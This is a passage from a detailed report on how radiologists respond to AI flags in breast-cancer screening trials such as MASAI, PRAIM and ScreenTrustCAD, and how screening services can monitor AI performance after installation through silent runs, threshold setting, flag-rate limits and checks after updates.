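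*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a system, presented at a conference in December 2026, that displays each result in one of three zones: a reliable positive, a reliable negative, or an uncertain zone in which radiologists should rely on their own judgement. Mean sensitivity was 95% with the zones (93% in the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly.

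Programmes should wait for full publication before acting on these figures. All three sensitivities are exact multiples of one-sixtieth, so they may come from as few as 60 decisions about cancers. The test set was also very unlike screening. Without AI, about a third of the examinations that readers called negative contained cancer, compared with about one in 650 in the imaginary programme used earlier. Manisha Bahl, the Harvard radiologist who discussed the results with Hall, said larger reader studies were needed.

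### One reading session

Suppose a reader in a double-reading programme has a list of 100 examinations. If her software performs like the one in the imaginary programme, it will flag eight or nine of them, and about one list in 11 will contain a cancer that the software doesn't flag. The routine below combines the experimental results with practical judgement, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

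1. She checks that the software has analysed every examination. It has failed on two, and she arranges for a second human to read both. She also hides the scores and "normal" tags in her worklist, because a tag that she sees before the images is advice given first. She doesn't try to catch up on a backlog at the same time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, found that reliance on AI rose under time pressure.

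2. She opens each examination with the AI output hidden, reads the radiographer's notes and compares the images with any earlier ones.

3. She saves a score from 1 to 5 for each breast, which reveals the AI output. In the 37th examination, she has noticed a faint distortion in the left breast and given it a 3.

4. The software gives that examination a low score and marks nothing. She looks at the distortion again in the other view and searches for earlier images. If they showed the same distortion six years ago, she could reasonably lower her score. This is the woman's first screen, so she keeps the 3 and the examination goes to consensus. The low AI score is not a reason to change it. This rule will send some healthy women to consensus unnecessarily, since the Swedish radiologists were usually right to drop a suspicion after seeing AI output.

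5. In the 52nd examination, she has scored both breasts 1, but the software outlines a spot in the right breast. She recognises a surgical scar that has not changed since the last screen. Before dismissing the mark, she searches the rest of both breasts again in case a cancer lies elsewhere. She finds nothing, keeps her score and records "scar" as the reason. If she couldn't identify a harmless cause, she would raise the score to 2 and send the examination to consensus.

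6. When she and the software both find nothing, she closes the examination without another search. This applies to most of the list, and searching every one of these examinations twice would nearly double her reading time.

7. The second reader interprets the same examinations without seeing her scores or the AI output. If an examination goes to consensus, the group sees the scores she gave before and after opening the AI output, so it can reconsider any finding she dropped.

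## How staff in screening programmes have responded to the AI

In the routine above, an examination goes to consensus if the reader remains suspicious or can't explain an AI mark. A screening centre in Stockholm used a similar routine to screen nearly 55,000 women, and its consensus groups dismissed about 19 out of every 20 examinations that only the AI had flagged. Readers in the experiments had often followed the software too readily. It is hard to say whether the Stockholm groups dismissed its flags too readily, because most flags are false alarms.

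### Flags that only the software raised

In the Stockholm study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and Lunit's software each read every examination between April 2021 and June 2022. A flag from any of the three sent the examination to a consensus discussion. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues counted what the consensus groups did with each combination of flags.

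| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% |

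(The recalls in the table add up to 1,353, five more than the published total of 1,348.)

The groups recalled women three times as often when one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had, but cancer was six times as likely to be found in the women recalled after an AI-only flag. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the researchers' view that radiologists rely more on a colleague's flag than on the software's, which may limit the AI's benefit to screening.

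The 22% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. It covers only the 86 women the groups chose to recall, and a group that recalls only the most convincing AI flags will get a high figure whether or not the other 1,800 examinations contain cancers. The more important question is how many cancers the groups would have found by recalling more women. If they had recalled 14.2% of the AI-only examinations, as they did for examinations flagged by one radiologist, they would have recalled 182 more women. Six of those women would need to have cancer for the extra recalls to find it as often as the radiologists' own.

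Nobody knew whether there were six, because the interval cancers had not yet been diagnosed. Other studies allow a rough estimate. At the rate in MASAI's ordinary-reading arm, about 97 of the Stockholm women would have an interval cancer. In the Scottish study of Mia, the AI flagged about a third of interval cancers. If Lunit's software did the same, about 33 of the 2,272 AI-flagged women whom the groups did not recall would later be diagnosed. A random selection of 182 women from the AI-only group would include two or three of them. The true number is probably lower, since Lunit's software flagged a much smaller share of examinations than Mia did. The groups would have had to choose at least twice as well as chance to find six. They might have done so, but the published counts don't show that they were wrong to stop where they did.

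The gap between 14.2% and 4.6% also has reasons other than mistrust. The researchers point out that the AI may flag signs less obvious to a radiologist. And when only the AI flags an examination, two radiologists have already called it normal, compared with one when a radiologist flags it. Some of the gap would therefore appear even in a group that gave the software and a radiologist equal weight.

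Some flags raised only by the AI were very important. In one case, neither radiologist had flagged the examination of a 55-year-old woman, which scored 73. The group recalled her, and she had a 9 mm invasive cancer that had already spread to a lymph node.

Part of the AI's lead came from in situ cancers, which have not grown beyond the duct or lobule where they began and may never do so. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that the yield of AI-only recalls fell from 22% to 13% when the researchers counted only invasive cancers, while the yield for one radiologist's flags hardly changed, at 3.1%.

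The groups also gave little weight to the absence of an AI flag. Women whom the AI had not flagged accounted for 46% of all recalls (623 of 1,353) but only 8% of the cancers (18 of 235). A programme that never recalled such women would have spared 605 women without cancer a return visit and missed 18 cancers at screening. Human readers are there to catch these false negatives, so a programme shouldn't treat the low yield as a fault to correct through training. It could reasonably ask for a clearer finding before recalling a woman whom only one radiologist has flagged.

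A British study offers better evidence on whether people dismiss correct flags, because the outcomes were already known. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past examinations of 50,000 women with long follow-up, and had 22 readers arbitrate 8,732 of them as they would at work. Besides dismissing the correct flags mentioned earlier, the arbitrators dismissed many false ones, which raised specificity. Both happened in the same step, so arbitrators who dismiss fewer correct flags will also dismiss fewer false ones unless they get better at telling them apart.

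### Alerts after a normal reading

PRAIM, the German study of Vara's software, recorded individual responses to its alerts. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists, and compared examinations that at least one radiologist had read in Vara's viewer with those that neither radiologist had read there. In the AI-supported group of 260,739 women, the software rated 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for its safety net. In 2,233 of them, radiologists saw the safety-net alert after first calling the examination normal.

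Readers accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts (48%) and rejected 1,156. Staff then recalled about half of the women whose alerts the readers had accepted (541). Of those recalled, 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI-supported group.

Eisemann and colleagues state that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers. This probably overstates the benefit, because Germany uses double reading and the other radiologist could have flagged some of the same examinations without help. Even so, the alerts led readers to 12% of the cancers found in the group, while prompting them to reconsider fewer than one examination in a hundred.

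As with the Stockholm dismissals, each rejected alert either spared a healthy woman a recall or missed a chance to find a cancer early. The team planned to use two to three years of follow-up to find out which. They also noted that some cancers in the rejected group might never have caused symptoms, in which case dismissing the alert would have benefited the woman.

The "normal" tag could also lead radiologists to search less, and PRAIM's published counts allow a rough check on this. The software classified every examination, including those in the comparison group. Among the examinations it classed as normal, radiologists found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations in the AI-supported group and 25 in 107,164 in the comparison group. At the comparison group's rate, the AI-supported radiologists would have found about 36.

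Omission errors would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small enough that chance is also a plausible explanation. The AI-supported readers recalled slightly more of the women with "normal" tags (1.2%, against 1.1%), which doesn't suggest that they had stopped looking. The German radiologists could also choose which examinations to read with AI, which may have changed how many cancers each group contained.

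### What happened when readers could choose

PRAIM's radiologists chose for each examination whether to report it in Vara's viewer or their usual one. The "normal" tags were already visible in the worklist, and some radiologists read all the tagged examinations quickly in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest.

They had practical reasons. Marks made in one viewer did not display properly in the other, so consensus conferences ran more smoothly if everyone had used the same software. Vara's viewer also lacked synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images together and helps with difficult cases.

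This habit made the two groups hard to compare, because examinations with cancer tended to end up in the group without AI. The researchers had to change their analysis to give most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, taking account of which radiologists read them and whether the software had tagged them as normal. The adjustment made a large difference to the results.

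| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, AI-supported reading found 17.6% more cancers (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) with no increase in recalls. Before adjustment, the AI-supported group had a higher recall rate and a smaller advantage in cancer detection. Eisemann and colleagues tested the adjustment method on a comparison that the AI could not have affected and found a difference of only 0.8%, though with a margin of about 11 percentage points either way. The adjustment probably works in the right direction, but the finding that recalls did not increase depends entirely on it.

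The radiologists' choice of software also affected the women being screened. In the comparison group, 3,140 examinations were suspicious enough for a safety-net alert, but none could appear because nobody was using the viewer that displayed them. If those alerts had led readers to cancers at the same rate as alerts in the AI-supported group, they would have led to about 160, some of which the readers will have found anyway. Radiologists who switched software for difficult cases lost the alerts where they were most likely to help. A programme that wants the alerts should show them in the software its readers already prefer.

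In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how clinics in Thailand used the company's AI system to check photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too low in quality, often because the room was not dark enough. Under the rules, those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse thought the photograph was readable. Nurses retook photographs, and some discouraged patients from taking part to save them the journey, neither of which would appear in a record of how often staff agreed with the AI.

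### MASAI: good results and many dismissed flags

In the Swedish MASAI trial, a computer randomly assigned women to the trial arms, so readers could not choose which examinations went to which arm. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which arm they would read. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that readers in the AI arm could see each examination's score in the worklist before they opened it. The AI's marks stayed hidden until they had finished their own reading.

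The MASAI researchers deliberately displayed the AI's scores early so that readers would raise fewer false alarms when cancer was unlikely and miss fewer cancers when it was likely. They call this a beneficial bias. Displaying scores early goes against the advice to hide them until the reader has recorded an opinion, and the trial's good results are a reason to hold that advice less firmly. But the trial never compared early scores with hidden ones, so it can't show that displaying them early helped.

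Radiologists did 61,248 readings in the AI arm, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the ordinary arm. They found 338 cancers in the AI arm and 262 in the ordinary arm, with only seven more false alarms in the AI arm (772 against 765).

Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm (82 cancers) and 1.76 in the ordinary arm (93 cancers). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers. It met that standard, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was nearly seven percentage points higher with AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031).

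Sensitivity rose mainly because radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI arm. Only 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. Most of the other 65 would probably not have been noticed within two years. Some would have appeared at the next screen or later, perhaps at a worse stage, and some might never have caused harm. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, though none of the increase came from the lowest grade, which is the least likely to need treatment.

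The trial also recorded how radiologists responded to the strongest flags. The software labelled about 1% of examinations as extra high risk, and readers had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously harmless. The table uses data on the first 39,996 women in the AI arm, from Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

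| AI score | Examinations | Recalled | Cancers found | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9, one reader | 36,815 | 440 (1.2%) | 36 | 8% |
| 10 but not extra high risk, two readers | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 32% |
| Extra high risk, two readers | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 72% |

Radiologists dismissed 301 of the 490 strongest flags. Recalling all of those women would have increased the arm's recalls by about a third. Hernström and colleagues take the dismissals as evidence that radiologists need the final say, and the steady false-alarm rate supports this view. However, 72% of the women recalled from this group had cancer, so some of those who were nearly recalled may have had it too. The arm had 82 interval cancers, but that total doesn't show how many followed dismissed flags.

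Lång and colleagues also concluded that the scores and marks had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false-alarm rate had not risen. That rate can show whether readers accept false marks, but not whether they search less after a low score, which is another form of automation bias. Having one reader instead of two also tends to reduce false alarms, which could have offset some that the marks caused.

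The later interval cancer results are better evidence about missed cancers and are reassuring for the programme as a whole, but they are less informative about how an individual radiologist reads an examination with a low score. Radiologists found six cancers among the 30,464 examinations that scored 1 to 7, or about one in 5,000. At 50 examinations an hour, the pace that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would read such examinations for about 100 hours to find one cancer. The trial can't show whether radiologists unaware of the low scores would have found more.

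### Smaller gains and an older failure

A Hungarian screening service introduced AI in stages, as an extra reader that could send an examination to arbitration. The live phase included 15,953 women. Eisemann and colleagues note that most of the additional cancers found were aggressive. Hernström and colleagues put the increase in cancers found in the live phase and in ScreenTrustCAD at 4–5%, compared with 29% in MASAI.

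Hernström and colleagues suggest that the difference may be due to when radiologists saw the AI output. In MASAI, they had the scores and marks while they were reading. In ScreenTrustCAD, they saw the output only at the consensus discussion, after both radiologists had reached a decision, and the group then dismissed nearly all the AI-only flags. This would fit the veterinary experiment, in which people who had committed to an answer seldom changed it. But the programmes also used different software, and the 4% figure from Stockholm compared one radiologist using the AI with two radiologists, so the timing may explain little of the gap.

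The same software might have done harm if readers had accepted its flags more readily. American clinics adopted an older generation of computer-aided detection years before deep learning. Lång and colleagues cite a study by Fenton and colleagues in which detection of in situ cancers rose from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms after clinics introduced the older software (p = 0.09), with no matching rise in invasive cancers. Other research found more false alarms and higher costs, and Lång and colleagues conclude that using the older software in screening could not be justified.

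Older systems were especially sensitive to calcifications, a typical sign of in situ cancer, so a reader who followed their marks would find more in situ cancers and send more healthy women for tests. Current systems rank examinations much better, but they also mark many harmless calcifications. In MASAI, readers kept false alarms from rising by dismissing most of the AI's flags. If a programme persuaded its readers to trust the AI more and did nothing else, false alarms could rise.

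### How responses change with time

Most of the screening results come from readers' first year or two with AI, and the longest record of later use comes from hospital care. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) tracked 389 radiologists and 117,063 CT scans at a large academic health system that introduced AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The AI looked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. When it detected one, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert.

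Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. They disagreed with its negative results in only 2–3% of cases throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two explanations for the fall. Radiologists may have learned from later results that the alerts were usually right, or they may have become used to deferring to them. Agreement rates look the same in both cases. During the study, the developers also improved how the software displayed its results, which may have made correct alerts easier to accept.

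Individual radiologists varied widely around the average. Even after years of use, some rejected half of the AI's positive results while others accepted nearly all of them, and how often they agreed was not clearly related to their experience. The researchers also measured how often each radiologist moved the cursor over an alert to see more. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of positive results, compared with 81% both for those who rarely looked (8% of alerts) and for those who looked most often (45%). The researchers think those who rarely looked were bypassing the AI and those who looked most often were checking it closely. If so, a manager could not distinguish the two groups by their agreement rate alone.

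These patients had symptoms, and clots were far more common among them than cancer is in screening. Radiologists at that hospital had good reason to trust the alerts, because most were correct. In breast screening most flags are false, however long the reader has used the software. If screening readers came to trust the flags as much, they would recall many more healthy women.

In the MASAI trial's report on its first 80,000 women, radiologists in the AI arm found 20% more cancers than those in the control arm, but over the whole trial they found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had got used to the AI and trusted it more after seeing its flags confirmed in the clinic. Subtracting the first report's figures from the full results leaves about 26,000 women, among whom radiologists found 94 cancers in the AI arm and 59 in the control arm, a difference of more than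 50%.

That jump is large, but with so few cancers it could easily be due to chance. By the same subtraction, radiologists recalled about 40% of the women with extra-high-risk flags in the last part of the trial (66 of 165), close to the 38.6% they recalled in the first part. This counts against the explanation, since any increase in their trust in the AI didn't show in how they handled its strongest flags. They may have become better at using the marks on less obvious examinations, but these totals can't show whether they did.

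### Why experiments and consensus meetings seem to disagree

A consensus group discusses only flagged examinations, so its records can show staff dismissing AI flags but not readers relying too much on the absence of a flag, as the Nottingham readers seem to have done. Both faults can exist in one programme, and even in one radiologist, who might close an unflagged examination too quickly and later argue against a correct flag in the consensus meeting.

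The lung-scan results are consistent with this pattern, since radiologists accepted 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They don't prove it, because negative results are also more often correct.

The two settings also differ in who sees the AI output and when. In most of the experiments, one person saw it while still forming or revising an opinion. The Stockholm groups met after two radiologists had read the images without AI. When only the AI had flagged a case, acting on the flag meant overturning two normal readings, which was harder than doing nothing.

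A flag is also much less likely to indicate cancer in screening than in a test. In the Nottingham test set, 26 of the 40 examinations that the software flagged contained cancer (65%). In Stockholm, 217 of the 3,002 examinations flagged by the AI led to a cancer diagnosis (7%), as did 19 of the 1,886 flagged only by the AI (1%). Someone who accepts most flags will do reasonably well in the test but would recall more people than the clinic could handle in a real programme.

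Radiologists read differently in a test than in a screening programme, even without AI. In the experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the study radiologists flagged 59% of the examinations when reading without AI, whereas the original screening radiologists had flagged 34%. A test also lacks the consequences of a real recall, which brings back a frightened woman who is probably healthy.

In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 227 radiologists judging chest X-rays gave the AI's predictions too little weight rather than too much. They gave their answers as probabilities, whereas the mammography experiments mostly counted how often people were right when the AI was wrong. The same radiologist could underrate the AI on average and still repeat a particular mistake it made.

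A programme therefore can't work out its readers' habits from published experiments or from its consensus records alone. It would learn more from readers' saved first opinions, provided it also checks those for examinations the AI didn't flag.

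## Checking that the AI still works after installation

Saved first opinions show how readers respond to the AI, but a programme also has to check whether the software still performs as it did at purchase. Five radiology societies ask departments to test accuracy on their own population before use and to watch for drift afterwards (*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*). Public agencies stress monitoring but hardly say which methods to use, according to *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of the field.

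| Check | When | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent run on local examinations | Before readers see any output | The screening service and the maker, with a radiologist reviewing disagreements |
| Setting the threshold | During the silent run | The lead radiologist and programme manager decide, and the maker changes the setting |
| Counts of flags, recalls and disagreements | Daily to monthly | A named member of staff, with help from IT |
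| Fixed set of local cases | At regular intervals and before any AI update | A medical physicist or data analyst, with a radiologist |
| Repeat checks | After any change to the AI or the X-ray equipment | The same named person, whom the physicist warns in advance |

The named person comes from the Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), which recommends that someone in each department take responsibility for monitoring and report to the clinical director. The rest of the division of work is one workable arrangement among several. Manufacturers have a separate legal duty to monitor their products. However, Clemente García-Hidalgo, a Spanish radiologist, argues in AuntMinnieEurope's *EU AI Act brings radiology AI oversight into daily practice* that departments must also be able to recognise when the AI performs poorly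 on their own patients.

British regulations in force since October 2024 require providers to keep a list of the software that helps interpret X-ray images, with the current version and the year they installed it. The service should record the exact installation date, because the year alone is not precise enough to trace a jump in how often the AI flags images to an upgrade. It should also record the installation date of the software on each X-ray machine.

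### A silent run on local examinations

In a silent run, the software analyses current examinations while readers work without seeing its output, so it can't affect any woman's result. The run tests the software on today's images, but almost none of them have known outcomes yet. A service therefore also needs to test the software on archived images, which are older but have known outcomes.

Google's evaluation in the NHS had an archive part and a silent part. For the archive part, Kelly and colleagues ran the company's system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five English screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader flagged 43.7%, with specificities of 94.3% and 95.2% respectively. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers also counted interval cancers and cancers found at the next screen three years later.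 Two of the services, with 12 sites across London, then ran the system silently on 9,266 examinations between November 2023 and February 2024.

A silent run also tests how well the AI connects to the rest of the screening service. The AI finished its reading a median of 18 minutes after the examination, compared with two days for the first human reader. But the national screening software could not accept AI results automatically, and eight of the nine services the team interviewed still used paper to track each woman's examination.

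Someone should also count the examinations that the software does not read. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the companion study, Google's system excluded 8.7% of women, for reasons such as breast implants or a missing or extra view.

### Setting the threshold

Kelly and colleagues used each service's older images, taken around 2016, to set its starting threshold. After about two weeks of the silent run, the AI was recalling more than twice as many women as the first reader at both services. The team couldn't yet know which women had cancer that everyone had missed, so it used the recall rate as a stand-in for accuracy. Its limits were an AI recall rate no more than two percentage points above the first reader's and fewer than 2.5 times the usual number of arbitrations. The team used the new data to make the threshold stricter.

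| | AI recall rate | First reader's recall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, starting threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2, starting threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Service 1 only just met the first limit. Service 2 was still more than five points above its first reader, so one adjustment wasn't enough there.

The AI ranked examinations as well in the silent run as in the archive, with an AUC for individual breasts of 0.98 in both. Kelly and colleagues blame the eight-year gap between the two sets of images. In that time the services acquired newer X-ray machines and the readers became more selective, especially at service 2. A service that sets its threshold on archived images should therefore use the most recent ones that have adequate follow-up, and still expect to change the threshold later.

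Making the threshold stricter until the recall rate looks right can make the AI miss more cancers, and the silent run could not measure how many. The two services found 73 cancers in the whole period, split between two sites and two thresholds, and the researchers followed the women for only three months.

The threshold also determines how many examinations need arbitration. For the companion study, Google set the threshold using 10,000 local cases from each of two London centres, and the researchers then tested the system on 50,000 other women. Replacing the second reader with AI raised the share of examinations needing arbitration from 3.9% to 9.4% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. At the other centre, which arbitrates every recall, the share rose from 11.3% to 13.8%. Assuming one arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings, total reading time still fell by about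 40%.

Arbitration reduced the advantage of using AI. Before it, the first reader and the AI had between them flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, about twice the share that two human readers had flagged. Afterwards, only 8.8% were still marked for recall, compared with 5.9% with two human readers. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

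A service that judged this product by its output alone would have greatly overestimated how many early cancers it would find. The acceptance test should therefore include a trial arbitration, in which the usual arbitrators decide on a sample of flagged archive examinations with known outcomes. Introducing the AI in stages gives another chance to notice such problems. The Hungarian service described earlier piloted the AI at one centre, then at several, before full use (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*).

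### Routine counts

Once the AI is in use, the named person should count, for each X-ray machine:

- examinations for which the AI gave no result
- examinations it flagged
- examinations that only the AI flagged, and those that only a reader flagged
- arbitrations, recalls and cancers found

The two kinds of disagreement need separate counts because they can move in opposite directions and leave the total unchanged. In a chest X-ray example from the Royal College of Radiologists, disagreement between the AI and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. That would prompt a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring until someone finds the cause.

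The flag rate reacts faster than the other counts. If the imaginary programme reads 500 examinations a day and its software normally flags 8.5% of them, it flags about 42 a day. The daily rate varies by chance, with a standard error of √(0.085 × 0.915 ÷ 500), or 1.25 percentage points. A limit three standard errors above normal is 8.5 + 3.7 = 12.2%, or 61 flags. The daily rate would exceed that limit by chance roughly once in two years. If the flag rate tripled, as it did after the machine upgrade in the Grampian study, the software would flag nearly 130 women a day, and the programme could detect the problem on the first day.

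That works only if the whole programme changes at once. Suppose the programme has five machines, each used for 100 examinations a day, and an upgrade triples the flag rate on one of them. The programme's overall rate rises to 11.9%, just under the limit. The limit for a single machine is higher, at 16.9%, because rates based on fewer examinations vary more. But the upgraded machine would flag about 25.5% of its examinations, so it would almost certainly exceed that limit on the first day.

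The calculation assumes that the rate varies from day to day only by chance. In London, Kelly and colleagues found that both the AI's results and the readers' varied substantially from week to week. On a day with many first screens, the rate might exceed the limit even though nothing is wrong. A service should calculate its limits from several weeks of its own counts. It also needs a lower limit (4.8% in this example) to catch a system that flags too little.

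### What a normal dashboard cannot show

Suppose instead that the AI's sensitivity falls from 85% to 75% and nothing else changes. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, the software now flags 45 of the cancers instead of 51, and the total number of women flagged falls from 846 to 840. At 500 examinations a day, that is one fewer flag every three or four days, a drop that no chart of flag rates will reveal.

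Detecting the fall requires women whose cancer the programme already knows about. For a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time and catches a real fall of this size 80% of the time, the number of cancers is

[(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) ÷ 0.10]² ≈ 91

At six cancers per 1,000 women, this large programme would need about 15,000 examinations to reach 91 cancers, which would take it 30 days. By then the software will have failed to flag about nine more cancers than it would have before. A smaller service would take much longer to reach 91 cancers. In South Birmingham, for example, readers' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses during the eight months that Mia ran silently alongside them, according to an abstract by Samantha Smith and colleagues in *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024).

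Thirty days is also too optimistic, because a quarter of the 91 cancers will be interval cancers, which are diagnosed only later.

Known cancers make the AI look more sensitive than it is, because readers also miss some of the cancers it fails to flag. The more they depend on the AI, the fewer of these cancers they find. Suppose a single reader works with the AI, finds every cancer it flags and, like the readers in the Nottingham experiment, finds 39% of those it doesn't. If the AI's true sensitivity is 85%, its apparent sensitivity among cancers found at screening will be 93.6%. If its true sensitivity is 75%, the apparent figure will be 88.5%. A 10-point fall therefore looks like a fall of about five points, and detecting it takes about 175 known cancers instead of 91.

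Differences between groups of women take even longer to detect. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. At the detection rate in their own archive study, finding that many cancers would take 20,000 to 26,000 examinations. If a group makes up 5% of the women screened, the programme would have to screen at least 400,000 women to include enough women from that group. Only a national body that pools the results of many services could do this in a reasonable time.

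A steady flag rate is useful evidence that the images and settings haven't changed much, but it is very weak evidence that the software is finding cancers.

### A fixed set of local cases

A service can test the AI on old examinations from its archive instead of waiting for new cancers. It can assemble a set of perhaps 100 examinations with proven cancer and 800 confirmed as normal, taken from every type of machine it uses, and run the AI on that same set at regular intervals. The set should include interval cancers that were visible in hindsight, to test whether the AI finds cancers that readers miss.

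Unchanged software should give the same images the same scores every time. If a score changes, someone has altered the software or its settings, perhaps without telling the service. The service should not share its test images with the maker, which could tune the product to them.

Editorial comment on the Nottingham experiment also advises regular local testing. Paola Clauser's warning about software updates, mentioned earlier, is a good argument for it, since a department can't rely on its radiologists to notice a change.

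A national test could form part of these checks. British screening readers regularly take PERFORMS, a quality assurance scheme in which they interpret sets of difficult cases with known outcomes. In *Keeping AI on track*, Taib, James and colleagues (2025) ran two successive versions of Lunit's software on 10 of these sets (600 cases). The AUC was 0.93 for the older version and 0.94 for the newer one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specificity was 87.4% and 88.2%, respectively.

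More than 1,200 human readers had taken the same tests, with an average specificity of 79.0%. Comparing the software with these readers favours the software, because people, unlike software, flag more cases when a test set contains many cancers. Comparing versions of the software avoids this problem, and it produced a result without years of follow-up. But a national test set can't include images from a machine that a service installed last month, and this one was used to test the software without a human reader.

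### After an update to the AI

Updates may become more frequent. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes new European and American rules that let manufacturers update a model without seeking approval again if they have specified in advance how they will retrain it and monitor its quality in real use.

The version number doesn't indicate how much the software has changed. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara's maker says version 1.7.3 has the same algorithm as 1.7.0, while version 2.1 has a new architecture and more training data. The Norwegian comparison by Larsen and colleagues, described earlier, shows how the scores changed between versions 1.7 and 2.1.

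| Share with a score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.2% | 10.7% |
| Screen-detected cancers | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |
| Healthy women whom readers had recalled | 25.2% | 31.4% |

The newer version was better overall, with the AUC rising from 0.908 to 0.928. But it also gave a score of 10 to more of the healthy women whom the readers had recalled, so it would be more likely to agree with a reader's false alarm.

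Among the interval cancers, 23 rose to a score of 10 and 24 dropped below it, so the number scoring 10 fell by only one. Including screen-detected cancers, 116 of the 937 cancers, or one in eight, crossed the threshold in one direction or the other, but the share of all examinations scoring 10 rose by only half a percentage point. At 500 examinations a day, a rise that small would take about 55 days to exceed three standard errors.

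Of the 116 cancers that crossed the threshold, 81 moved up and 35 moved down. Both radiologists had called the examination normal for 20 of the 24 interval cancers whose scores fell from 10, so the older version's score might have been the only warning. Larsen and colleagues did not check where the software had placed its marks, so some of those high scores may have been correct by chance.

Before switching versions, a service should run the old and new software on its fixed set of images and list every cancer that the old version flagged but the new one doesn't. A radiologist can then judge whether those cancers have something in common, such as faint distortions, that readers should know about. All the Norwegian images came from one model of Siemens machine, so other services can't assume they would gain as much from the update.

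### After a change to the X-ray equipment

A fixed set of test images can't show whether the AI still works after the X-ray equipment changes. Its images predate the upgrade, so the AI will score them exactly as before even if it misjudges new examinations. The service needs images from the upgraded equipment. It can upgrade one machine first, run the AI in the background on the next few hundred examinations, and compare the flag rate with that machine's earlier rate. Meanwhile, two people read each examination without AI. If the rate has changed, the maker resets the threshold and the service tests again before readers see the AI's output.

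A machine from another manufacturer needs a longer test. Siemens makes 16% of the machines in the NHS programme, but only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's system came from Siemens machines. In the arbitration study, sensitivity on Siemens images was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI than with two human readers, though chance could explain the gap because only 35 of the cancers were on Siemens images. A silent run of a few hundred examinations would include only two or three cancers, so the service should also ask for results from a programme that has used the same AI and machine long enough to count its interval cancers.

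## What to do when the AI has failed

A failure often first shows up as one odd examination. Suppose the imaginary programme reads 500 examinations a day from five X-ray machines and uses its AI to decide which get a second reader. One afternoon a reader opens an examination that the AI gave a low score and no marks, and finds an obvious mass with spiky edges. She sends it to consensus and reports it to the person who monitors the AI. In English screening this counts as a near miss, which the *Screening incident glossary* defines as a situation that could have harmed a patient if chance or intervention had not prevented it.

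### One missed cancer or a fault

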